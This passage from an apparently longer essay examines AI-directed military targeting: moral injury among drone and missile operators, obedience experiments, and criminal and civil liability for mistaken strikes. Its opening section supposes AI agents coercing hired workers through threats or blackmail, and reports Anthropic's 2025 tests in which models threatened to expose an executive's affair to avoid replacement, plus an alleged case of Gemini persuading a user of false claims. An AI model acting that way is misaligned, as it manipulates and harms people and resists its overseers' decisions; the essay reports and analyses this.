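An AI agent might compel a person to act for it by threatening him, blackmailing him with something it has learned, or withholding pay or access that he cannot do without. Compulsion differs from deception in that it takes away the person's choice to refuse. A courier who does not know what is in the box has been deceived, but he could have turned the job down.

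Requesters already have some leverage because they control pay. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them applied for a job on RentAHuman, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Someone who has already worked several hours may agree to further demands in the hope of being paid. Still, the median price in February was $25 per worker, which most people can afford to give up. A worker who depends on a platform for a living is in a weaker position, but criminal law would rarely excuse them, because the defence of duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

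A requester who knows a worker's name and has photographs of him doing something illegal could blackmail him. YeckehZaare found that 30.9 per cent of the 779 tasks required proof of the worker's identity and 19.4 per cent required repeated work, availability or evidence. Neither study of RentAHuman reports that such blackmail has happened. In fictional office scenarios that Anthropic set up in 2025, language models sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced.

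A false threat can still push someone to act. According to the ABA Journal, the complaint against Google alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". A man who believes this may see no safe alternative to the next mission, and will not ask his father whether any of it is true. If the allegation is proved, this case would be the closest of these to compulsion. The software maintainer could read a stranger's warning because that argument was public, but conversations with chatbots are usually private.

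## Moral injury among operators

An operator who kills the wrong people from a console may never have been in danger. That makes his distress hard to fit into post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which researchers usually explain by fear. A soldier who survives an ambush may relive it for years and keep scanning the street for threats, because his body still reacts as if someone were about to shoot. In moral injury, which can occur alongside PTSD, the person's thoughts return to a wrong that he did or suffered, and guilt, shame or anger matter more than fear. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun et al., 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, describes drone operators whose vigilance turns inwards, to guilt and brooding, while a combat veteran's turns outwards.

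A PTSD diagnosis under DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Xue and colleagues think drone operators often don't meet this requirement because nobody threatens them. That reading is too strict, since the manual also counts repeated exposure to disturbing details through one's work, even on a screen. But a Patriot operator who destroys a friendly jet may see only a symbol disappear, and he could be deeply distressed without clearly qualifying under either reading.

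### Measuring it

Moral injury can come from an operator's own act or from betrayal by people he had reason to trust, and following the rules prevents neither. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that people may see their conduct as wrong even when it complied with the rules of engagement, so an operator cleared by an inquiry may still blame himself. Learning about wrongs by one's own group or institution can also cause moral injury, so an analyst who never fired a weapon may suffer after finding out what his unit did with his work.

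The paper mentions a survey of 1,232 veterans, healthcare workers and first responders, in which 47.3 per cent reported exposure to events that could cause moral injury. This is not a rate of moral injury, because many people go through such events without lasting distress. A questionnaire has to cover both the event and its effects, such as guilt, withdrawal from friends or a loss of meaning in work. The paper sorts people by their pattern of answers on one such questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale. This is sensible because a man who cannot forgive himself might get the same total score as one who cannot forgive his commander, but need different help.

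Any rate of moral injury also depends on how researchers define it. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the four terms in its title, and a survey that counts all moral distress will find far more cases than one that counts only the disorder.

### Drone crews

Researchers have studied drone crews more than any other group who kill from a distance through a screen. In their review, Xue and colleagues cite a large study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with a typical 10 to 18 per cent of deployed combat troops. They also cite Hernando Ortega, who found that no operator met the full criteria when he applied them strictly. Elsewhere they write that drone operators' rates equal or exceed those of some combat troops, but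 their main figure does not support this. The review has other errors, including a table that lists social isolation as a protective factor, so its general statements deserve some caution.

A lower PTSD rate among operators could mean that distance protects them, that they hide their symptoms, or that the criteria for PTSD exclude them. Whatever the reason, the rate does not measure how many operators have a moral injury.

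Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a diagnosis. These averages could still hide a few serious cases, because Nelson's 8.2 per cent, if it applied here, would be only three or four operators, too few to change the averages much. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety and PTSD but not moral injury, and the researchers worked for the Israeli armed forces, which may have made some operators reluctant to admit to problems.

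Drone crews also have reasons to be unwell that don't involve harming anyone. According to Xue and colleagues, they typically work 12-hour shifts for weeks or months, lose sleep and lack the company that deployed soldiers have. The most useful comparison is between crews who carry out strikes and crews who only watch, because both spend long hours at similar screens. The review reports more guilt, shame and brooding among strike crews, although it calls some of this evidence preliminary and says PTSD rates may not differ. If the two groups work similar hours, the extra guilt probably comes from the killing, but it could also arise because armed forces choose different people for the two jobs or because strike crews have to review footage of their own attacks.

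Crews who watch but don't fire have other troubles, including helplessness when they see people die and cannot intervene. Intelligence analysts are most like these crews, since they may follow a person for days and identify him for others to attack. The Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender don't fit either group, because they didn't watch the target for long or fire the weapon. Missile crews who learn afterwards that the "missile" they shot down was a colleague's aircraft don't fit well either.

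### What orders do to the sense of agency

Emilie Caspar, a psychologist at Ghent University, studies obedience using real electric shocks, unlike Milgram's fake ones. In Caspar (2021), *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, pairs of volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim". The experimenter sets the shock to a level the victim finds painful but tolerable, and the agent can see the victim's hand twitch on a screen. In some versions, the agent earns five cents per shock. Of about 800 people she had tested in earlier studies, only 27 disobeyed her orders, 21 of them to spare the other person. Since everyone had consented and the pain was mild, these results do not show how many people would do serious harm.

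Caspar studies how orders change the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its results. Asking people about this feeling directly is unreliable because they like to take credit and avoid blame, so she measures it through their perception of time. Each key press triggers a tone after a short delay, and the person who pressed the key estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move. A shorter estimate therefore suggests a stronger sense of agency.

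Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, compared free choices with orders among 39 civilian students and 38 junior officer cadets. Because some people give longer estimates than others, they converted each one into a standard score:

*z* = (estimate − the person's average estimate) / the person's standard deviation.

Orders lengthened the civilians' estimates by about a quarter of a standard deviation, from an average of −0.17 when they chose freely to 0.11 under orders. The junior cadets' estimates hardly differed between the two conditions. Whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders made no difference. In a second study, 30 senior cadets resembled the civilians (−0.13 when they chose freely and 0.09 under orders), while neither 28 junior cadets nor 27 privates showed a significant difference.

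Caspar and colleagues conclude that working under a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people are free to choose, and that officer training may restore it, but their time estimates do not establish this. Subtracting each person's average removes any overall difference between people, so someone whose estimates are the same in both conditions will score near zero in both, whether he feels a lot of agency throughout or very little. The scores do show that orders made less difference to junior cadets and privates. The direct comparison between senior and junior cadets' free choices was also not statistically significant.

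Their other measure, the brain's electrical response to the tone, does not have this problem. In the second study, junior cadets' response fell from 10.3 to 7.7 microvolts under orders, while senior cadets' stayed close to 11. Privates had a weaker response than senior cadets both with and without orders. This is better evidence that future officers keep attending to the results of their actions when they follow orders. But the tone sounded whether or not the victim got a shock, so the response does not measure concern for the victim.

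The researchers compared different people at each career stage, so it is unclear whether training caused the differences. They did check whether cadets with a strong sense of agency were more likely to stay in the military, and found they were less likely to.

Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) found the same basic effect of orders in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, where participants met online, caused a financial loss and never took a turn as the victim. Caspar also reports that orders reduce people's guilt and their empathy for the victim's pain. Guilt is closer to moral injury than a judgement of time is, but guilt over a mild shock to a consenting partner is very different from guilt over a death.

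Refusing an order may not restore the sense of agency. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, people's time estimates suggested less agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, especially among officer cadets. The evidence for a larger effect in cadets is weak, because it only just passed one statistical test and another gave slight evidence against it. The overall finding is odd, since refusing usually takes more deliberation than complying. Either disobeying feels less like one's own act than obeying does, or time estimates are sensitive to something besides agency.

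### Advice from AI

Similar experiments with AI advice have begun, some with soldiers. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to play drone operators. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, while others set a military gain against a risk to civilians or infrastructure. After seeing the outcome, participants rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

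The average responsibility rating was 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. Time pressure lowered the rating by about two points. These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The researchers report only one effect on the number of attacks, which came from the type of scenario. The advice may therefore have made people feel less responsible without changing how often they attacked.

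Caspar's time measure may not be valid when people work with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that the measure tracked sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. *Working with an online artificial partner* (2025) found that an artificial partner strengthened people's sense of agency on an implicit measure but weakened it in their own reports. A study of an AI-directed crew could therefore reach the wrong conclusion if it used only one kind of measure.

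### Protection or further injury

These results make it plausible that a machine's advice protects operators. If guilt depends on how much a person feels an act was his own, he should feel less of it when a machine shared in the decision. Experiments on delegation fit this idea. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the other person less, and those who usually cared more about others were more likely to involve it. The relief may therefore come at someone else's expense. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people faced a similar temptation because they could let a machine report their die rolls. But participants in these studies could choose whether to involve the machine, and a missile crew usually can't.

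Following a machine's direction could instead make the moral injury worse. An operator who weighed the evidence and got it wrong can at least review his reasons, but one who followed a symbol he could neither understand nor check may conclude that he killed people for no reason. If his superiors then blame him, putting him in Elish's moral crumple zone, he suffers from betrayal as well as guilt.

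It is uncertain how often others would blame the operator. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises conflicting research. In one study, people held a self-driving car less responsible for a crash than a human driver, while in another they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. In a third, people held a human drone pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike to save a child than for launching it, so an operator who overrules a recommendation to fire may be blamed more than one who follows it.

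*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* supports the idea that AI involvement reduces the blame people receive. Readers' ratings of a human's responsibility for a legal decision fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7 as the AI's part grew. However, the stories they read also gave the human less authority when the AI did more, so they may have judged the human's responsibility correctly. An operator's career also depends more on an inquiry than on readers' opinions.

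Both predictions could be right at different times. Salatino's participants rated their responsibility straight after a simulated attack. A real operator may feel little responsibility at the console and much more a week later, when he learns who died. He may also feel guilty about how little he felt at the time.

To test the predictions, researchers would need to follow crews for months or years, measuring guilt and betrayal separately. They would compare operators who made similar mistakes with and without a machine's recommendation, and record which operators could have checked the recommendation and whom the inquiry blamed. If machines protect operators from moral injury, those who followed a recommendation should, a year later, feel less guilt than those who acted without one, and no more anger at their superiors. If machines make the injury worse, distress should be greatest among operators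 who could not check the recommendation but were blamed for following it.

Mistaken killings are too rare for a large study of this kind, so researchers will have to rely partly on simulations. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) provides a suitable design, in which 31 cadets decided whether to attack when given no help, processed information or a recommendation. Researchers could extend it by telling participants that the machine had been wrong and interviewing them a month later. Until somebody does such work, the direct evidence on AI-directed crews will remain thin, and neither prediction is secure enough to guide an armed force.

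### A platoon leader's account

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit other Rangers. One man had a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) remembers a panicked radio call and his stomach dropping. He told his commander at once that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

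All of his information came from people or equipment that people operated, and no AI advised him. But like the crews who fired on White's F/A-18, he received several reports that agreed and were all wrong. Their agreement did not make him feel less responsible, then or 17 years later. He had chosen to trust men he knew, and it may be easier to accept responsibility for that than for trusting software that somebody else bought.

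Ramos's account does not describe a diagnosis or lasting symptoms, and both wounded men apparently survived, so it is not evidence of what a mistaken killing does to a person. He is also arguing that AI which flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, but that a machine should not make the decision. Someone who blamed others, or who could not bear to discuss what happened, would be less likely to write such an essay.

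### Care after an incident

Care for these crews has to draw on work with other veterans. An operator first needs an honest account of what happened, including what he could have known at the time. A member of the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado might blame himself for the rest of his life if he heard only that waiting would probably have saved the jet. He also needs to hear that the crew could not have known this. He might not believe an account that blamed only the machine, because he remembers launching the missile.

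A patient can overcome fear by learning that the danger has passed, but a therapist treating moral injury cannot tell a man that he did not kill someone when he did. They can work out together how much of the responsibility is his. Xue and colleagues note that guilt, shame and harsh beliefs about oneself help sustain symptoms, which is a reason to discuss them directly. Litz and colleagues proposed an imagined conversation with a forgiving moral authority, such as a respected relative or coach, followed by some way of making amends. This suits a person who blames himself, but someone whose commanders lied to him may need an admission from them, which a therapist cannot provide.

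Colleagues can help because they know the console and can say truthfully whether they would have made the same mistake. Xue et al. list social support among the main protections against PTSD, and drone crews often have little of it. But after a shootdown, the operator's closest colleagues may be witnesses in the inquiry or have their own conduct to defend. Peers from another unit who are cleared to hear the details would be a safer choice.

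Secrecy rules may bar an operator from telling his family or a civilian therapist what the system displayed. While the Pentagon withholds its report on Minab, the staff who handled that target may not know whose error killed the children. They are left to guess at their own share of the responsibility, and may rely on rumours to do so.

Scapegoating an operator can cause moral injury by the second route, betrayal, but punishing nobody does not always prevent it, as the anger of the *Gettysburg* aircrews suggests. Armed forces can at least keep therapy separate from the investigation, so that operators can talk about what they did without giving evidence against themselves.

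## Who is responsible: operators, commanders, makers or states

Suppose an operator in a targeting cell opens the next entry on the day's list. The system describes a building as an enemy command post and recommends a strike. The record is nine years old, and the building is now a primary school. The operator's commander has told the cell to follow the system unless an entry is obviously wrong. The operator approves the strike after 20 seconds, and the missile kills 40 children. This invented case resembles Minab, but too little evidence about Minab is public to judge any individual there.

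The Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, not states or companies. The court could not automatically take up the Minab strike, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, wrote that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Any answer about criminal responsibility is therefore a prediction of what judges would decide.

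### What the operator meant to do

Article 30 of the *Rome Statute* requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends an act if he means to do it, and intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance if he is aware that it exists. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), a guide for its judges, applies Article 30 by default when the definition of a crime does not specify the defendant's state of mind.

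Three war crimes might fit the strike: attacking civilians, attacking a building used for education that is not a military objective, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The first requires that the attacker intended civilians to be the object of the attack, as the judges noted in the trial of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network. The operator meant to hit the building but believed it was a command post, so the first crime does not fit him. He did not know that children were inside, so the other two do not fit him either.

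Article 32 leads to the same result. A mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, excludes responsibility if it negates the state of mind the crime requires. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest that the issue is whether the operator's reliance on faulty AI intelligence was a reasonable mistake, but that test would be stricter than the Statute's. At the ICC, carelessness matters mainly as evidence that the operator did not believe the entry. An operator who sincerely believed it is not guilty of these crimes, even if he spent only 20 seconds checking it.

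Suppose the operator notices a football pitch beside the building, thinks there is an even chance that the building is a school, and approves the strike anyway. He has been reckless, meaning he consciously took a substantial and unjustified risk. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that recklessness is not generally enough under Article 30. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did accept it for the crime of attacking civilians, following a Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol. The two courts could therefore reach different verdicts on the same operator. The UN mission's finding that the Minab strike was reckless does not settle whether the ICC could have convicted anyone for it.

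A known error rate raises a harder problem. If a share *e* of the entries on a list is wrong, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one mistaken strike in *n* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the entries on target lists are wrong and that everyone knows it. An operator who approves a single entry runs a 1 per cent risk of a mistaken strike, but a commander who adopts a list of 1,000 should expect about ten, with a 99.996 per cent chance of at least one. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. Coco notes that the ICC has generally required a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome, which this commander has.

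The defence would answer that a charge concerns a particular attack, and that the commander thought each attack 99 per cent likely to hit a real military target. The prosecutor's reading would make a criminal of almost any general who fights a long war with imperfect intelligence. The defence has the better argument under the present wording. But the calculation shows that the person who adopts a list can foresee far more of the harm than the person who approves one entry on it.

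### Orders and threats

An operator on trial might say that he only did what the system told him. Article 33 of the *Rome Statute* allows a plea of superior orders only if the defendant was legally obliged to obey the government or superior who gave the order, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

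A machine's recommendation does not meet the first condition, because a government or superior must have legal authority over the soldier, and software has none. A soldier who rejects an entry on the machine's list is not disobeying anyone unless a person has ordered him to follow the list.

In the school case, the commander did give such an order, and the system filled in the details. Military law would normally oblige the operator to obey, and an order to strike a command post looks lawful, so the plea would be open to him. But he would hardly need it, because someone who honestly believes he is attacking a command post lacks the intent for the crime.

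Superior orders matter more to an operator who knows the facts but misunderstands the law. Suppose he knows the school is full but thinks an enemy radio on its roof makes it a lawful target, however many children are inside. The court would ask whether the illegality was manifest. With hundreds of children inside, it almost certainly was, so the commander's instruction to follow the system would not excuse him.

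The first additional protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who orders his staff to approve every entry without looking, when they have time to check, breaches that duty if his state has accepted the protocol. But the Rome Statute does not make a failure to verify a crime in itself, so prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody had the intent required for one of the listed war crimes.

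Duress is a narrow defence. Article 31 requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else. The threat need not come from a person; circumstances can also create it. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. An operator who fears only a shouting superior, a bad report or prison does not meet this test.

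Courts have been strict about duress even when the threat was real. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, told the Yugoslavia tribunal that he had helped shoot prisoners near Srebrenica because he would otherwise have been shot himself. In 1997 a majority of the tribunal's appeal judges held that duress could not fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people, though it could reduce his sentence. He received five years in prison. The Rome Statute, by contrast, does not exclude duress as a defence for killing.

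### The commander

Under the command responsibility rules in Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a superior is liable for crimes by people under his effective control if he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This applies to a military commander if he knew or should have known of the crimes. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

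The commander in the school case controlled the operator, told him to follow the list, and perhaps should have known that many of the records were old. But a commander can be liable for failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate committed one. If the operator made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, so the commander cannot be liable on that ground.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close this gap by treating the AI as a "digital subordinate". A commander traditionally has to train subordinates, intervene to stop violations and discipline offenders. For software, they argue, training becomes proper design and testing, and intervention becomes monitoring the system and halting it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the system. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts of the system they control,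 because the choice of a threshold or a training dataset can shape an attack more than anything an officer does in the field.

Coco objects that an AI system is a tool, and controlling a tool differs from controlling people. A tool cannot form criminal intent, so it commits no crime for its commander to prevent. Calling it a subordinate therefore does not solve the original problem. The idea is also hard to extend to developers, because many of them are civilians and the negligence standard that Scharf and Bazzy want to use would not apply to them under Article 28. Judges would have to stretch the article both to count a tool as a subordinate and to hold civilian developers to that standard.

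The case against a commander is stronger when mistakes are repeated. In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), the law professor Chris Jenks imagines a piloted aircraft and an AI-enabled one under the same commander. Each attacks a school misidentified as an enemy command post. The commander learns of both mistakes and sends both aircraft out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks the commander is criminally liable if he knew or should have known this would happen and could have stopped it.

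That is a fair moral judgement, but command responsibility is an awkward way to reach it, since the pilot may have made honest mistakes too. Prosecutors would do better to charge the commander with committing the crime himself. Coco discusses a general who deploys an autonomous weapon that has already mistaken civilians for fighters. Where recklessness is enough for guilt, a court could convict him as the main perpetrator. At the ICC, prosecutors would probably have to show that he was almost certain the weapon would make the same mistake again. The case is easy if a commander knows that the target is a school and lets an unsuspecting operator approve the strike, because he is using the operator as an innocent agent, like the woman who sends a courier with a bomb.

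### When the dead are on the same side

War-crimes law would hardly apply if the missile had hit an allied jet instead of a school. For the war crime of wilful killing, *Article 8 War crimes* requires that the Geneva Conventions protect the victim and that the killer know the facts that give rise to the protection. The conventions mainly protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, not a healthy pilot flying for the killer's own side. An act against someone on the same side can still be a war crime, and the ICC convicted Bosco Ntaganda in 2019 over the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in his own militia. But those crimes were deliberate, whereas the Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

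Military discipline can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers training in Afghanistan, killing four. He had seen gunfire and thought it was aimed at him. The Air Force charged him with manslaughter but later dropped the charge. In 2004 it found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. Discipline suits an operator who ignored his training, but the armed force judges its own members, often in secret, as after the *Gettysburg* shootdown. It also has no disciplinary power over the company that wrote the software.

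Bereaved families can try to sue the state for negligence. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres* bars service members and their families from suing the federal government over injuries that arise from military service. British courts recognise combat immunity but have limited it. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another by mistake, and the claimants said the Ministry of Defence should have provided better identification equipment and training. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case before trial, reasoning that immunity should not automatically cover decisions made far from the battlefield.

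The British approach is better for crews directed by machines. Courts have good reason not to second-guess an operator who had one minute to decide, and a commander who fears a lawsuit might hesitate when delay kills people. Neither reason applies to an official who spent two years choosing an identification system.

Suits against makers face separate obstacles. *Boyle* (1988) concerned a US Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. Under that ruling, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defence makes sense if the military chose the design, but less so for software whose behaviour the buyer cannot assess. Because the contractor must disclose only dangers it knew about,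 a company that never tested for a danger has nothing to disclose.

Civilian victims have not done better. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iran Air airliner, relatives of the dead sued the United States and several makers of the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because the government's immunity for wartime combat also covered the companies. The Raytheon suit over White's F/A-18 failed on state secrets grounds. These barriers protect real interests, but together they mean that American courts rarely examine whether a weapon's software was good enough.

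### Whether there is a gap

In the school case, somebody decided not to have a nine-year-old record checked, though anyone could have predicted that it might be wrong. Forty children are dead, and on the first version of the facts nobody is guilty of a war crime. This seems to be the outcome Matthias and Sparrow feared, but their argument concerns machines whose behaviour no person could predict. Here, the law lacks a crime that fits the decision, and there is no evidence of who made it.

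A system that keeps learning in the field fits their argument better. The Lieber Institute essay describes a weapon that adds targets to its library after legal review and may learn the wrong thing from an enemy ruse. Its owners might want some unpredictability, because a predictable force is easier to counter. Jenks accepts that nobody is criminally liable for an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But he would consider prosecuting the weapon's testers if they should have known that it might mistake schools for command posts and did nothing to limit the risk.

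Sceptics reply that human soldiers leave the same gap. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is responding, points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime. He thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing one. This is a strong reply to the claim that AI creates a new kind of impunity, since an operator who relied on a paper map with an outdated label would be acquitted too.

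But Heller's comparison requires error rates for both people and machines. Bo notes that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that accuracy measured on one sample may not hold in new conditions. She also thinks the comparison misdescribes how armed forces use AI, because most targeting decisions involve both people and software. One soldier's misjudgement also usually affects only one attack, whereas a bad threshold can affect every name on a list. The choice that multiplied the errors may be blameworthy even if each error is as innocent as a human one.

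Bo therefore wants the law to deal with the errors of the whole system of people and software. In the school case, an office didn't update the record, an engineer left its date off the screen, and a commander allowed 20 seconds per entry. By the time the operator saw the entry, his mistake was almost inevitable. Bo cites the lawyer Jonathan Kwik's term for this, a "forced error". She expects prosecutors to shift their focus from people who carry out attacks to people who fail to supervise them, and from a defendant's intent to the risks he could foresee and understand.

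This is the most accurate account of how such deaths happen, but courts cannot yet apply it as a test. A court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty, and when twenty people each contributed a little, each can blame the other nineteen. Bo herself warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it disappears, and she quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on strikes after which "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". Article 30 also prevents the ICC from adopting a standard based on risk simply because it suits the technology.

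Scharf and Bazzy would supplement command responsibility with the rules on accessories, people who contribute to someone else's crime. Their model is Katanga, whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014 because he had helped supply and organise fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro, knowing what they intended. In the same way, they argue, someone who knowingly contributes to a targeting system with foreseeable risks should answer, as a "digital co-perpetrator", for what the system does. Engineers and officers would then no longer gain legal protection by staying ignorant of how their system works.

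Katanga's fighters, however, meant to attack civilians. The court convicted him under an article that covers contributions to a crime by a "group of persons" with a common purpose, and Coco doubts that this article can easily apply to an autonomous system without such a group behind it. In the school case, nobody wanted to hit a school. The proposal works only if an officer or engineer knew that other people intended a crime, and existing law already covers him then. Article 22 of the Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A defendant would argue that a "digital co-perpetrator" is such an extension, although Article 22 may not govern the rules on accessories.

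They argue for adapting the law instead of replacing it because a new treaty would take years, and they fear that reopening the Geneva Conventions would give governments a chance to weaken them. For the same reason they reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of a guilty mind. Coco describes a proposal by Christine Carpenter to use strict liability for exceptionally hazardous AI attacks, particularly in cyber warfare. This would make convictions easier, but courts would imprison people for terrible crimes without finding that they had done anything wrong.

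Liability without fault makes more sense for a state that pays compensation. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wrote in *War Torts* (2022) that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap". States owe reparations for unlawful acts, but no one owes anything for civilian harm that is lawful and unintended. She proposes that states pay for both. The parents in the school case would then not have to prove who left the date off the screen. The state is also best placed to prevent another mistake, because it bought the system, kept the records and set the pace of the attacks.

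Whether payment would change how a state behaves depends on the amount. A state that thinks only of money will pay for a check if

cost of the check per target < fall in the chance of a mistake × payment per mistake.

Suppose checking a recent photograph of the target cuts the chance of a mistaken strike from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If each mistake costs the state $1 million, it should be willing to spend up to $5,000 per target on the check. If each mistake costs $10,000, that limit falls to $50, which may not buy an hour of an analyst's time.

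The main obstacle to Crootof's proposal is that states would have to agree to it, and those that bomb the most have the most to lose. A government at war may also care more about speed than money. The parents would not learn what happened from a payment, however generous, and it would not remove a reckless commander. The proposal would therefore work best alongside criminal law and discipline. It remains the most promising answer for mistakes that were nobody's crime, because it does not depend on finding a crime.

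Elish's warning about the moral crumple zone applies in the meantime. Bo quotes her conclusion that as control over flight moved to automated systems, responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot", and adds that some cases involving self-driving cars show the same tendency. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

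The Patriot, Überlingen and *Gettysburg* cases fit this pattern only partly, since official blame fell mainly on managers, on a captain or on nobody. Operators may be more at risk from self-reproach and rumour than from courts, and quite often nobody answers for the harm. Some operators also deserve blame, such as the Uber driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Excusing her entirely because the company had designed the job badly would mean excusing almost anyone who works with a machine.

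### When it is fair to blame the operator

An operator who knows that a building is full of children and approves the strike deserves blame, whatever pressure he was under short of a threat to someone's life. Mistakes are harder to judge. An operator may deserve to be reprimanded or removed from his post for a mistake that no court would call a war crime, but only if he had a reasonable chance to avoid it.

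To be responsible, the operator must have known enough to see that a check was needed. In the school case, that depends largely on whether the screen showed the date of the record. If it showed that the entry was nine years old, and his training had taught him how often such entries are wrong, he had good reason to open a recent photograph. If the screen left the date out, the fault lies with the people who designed or accepted it. Skitka's experiment suggested that a general warning about system errors is not enough.

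The operator also needed time to make the check. He is responsible for the haste if he had half an hour and chose to spend 20 seconds, but the commander is responsible if he demanded 1,000 approvals a day from three people. A missile crew may have only a minute because of the missile's speed, which is nobody's fault, but someone still decided how well to prepare the crew.

The operator must have real power to refuse. Rejecting an entry must stop the strike, or at least delay it until someone has reviewed the entry again. If the next shift approves whatever the operator rejects, or the system returns the same entry an hour later with a higher priority, the operator's approval is a formality. The operator must also know how to refuse and have practised it.

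Finally, the armed force must protect people who refuse for good reasons, even if they turn out to be wrong. An operator who holds up a strike on a real command post may let its occupants escape and kill soldiers elsewhere. If his superiors punish him despite his reasonable doubts, everyone else in the cell will learn to approve. This protection cannot cover someone who refuses without any reason or who never approves anything. Even without protection, an operator who strongly suspects that he is looking at a school should accept a reprimand rather than approve the strike.

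These are all matters of degree, and the same questions apply to everyone above the operator. Commanders, officials and engineers usually had more time than he did, better access to the error rates and more power to change the procedure. In the school case, the operator had been ordered to follow the system and had 20 seconds per entry. If the screen hid the record's age, most of the blame belongs to the commander who set those conditions and the office that failed to keep the record current, and the operator deserves little or none. If the screen showed the date and he could have stopped to check, he shares the blame with them.

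## Rules and practices meant to keep people accountable

Operators depend on other people for the means to catch a machine's mistake before an attack, and several laws and military rules are meant to make those people provide the means. Most of the rules require that a person be able to oversee the machine, but hardly any require proof that the person catches its mistakes. The rules largely don't cover the software behind the target lists in Gaza and Iran.

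### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

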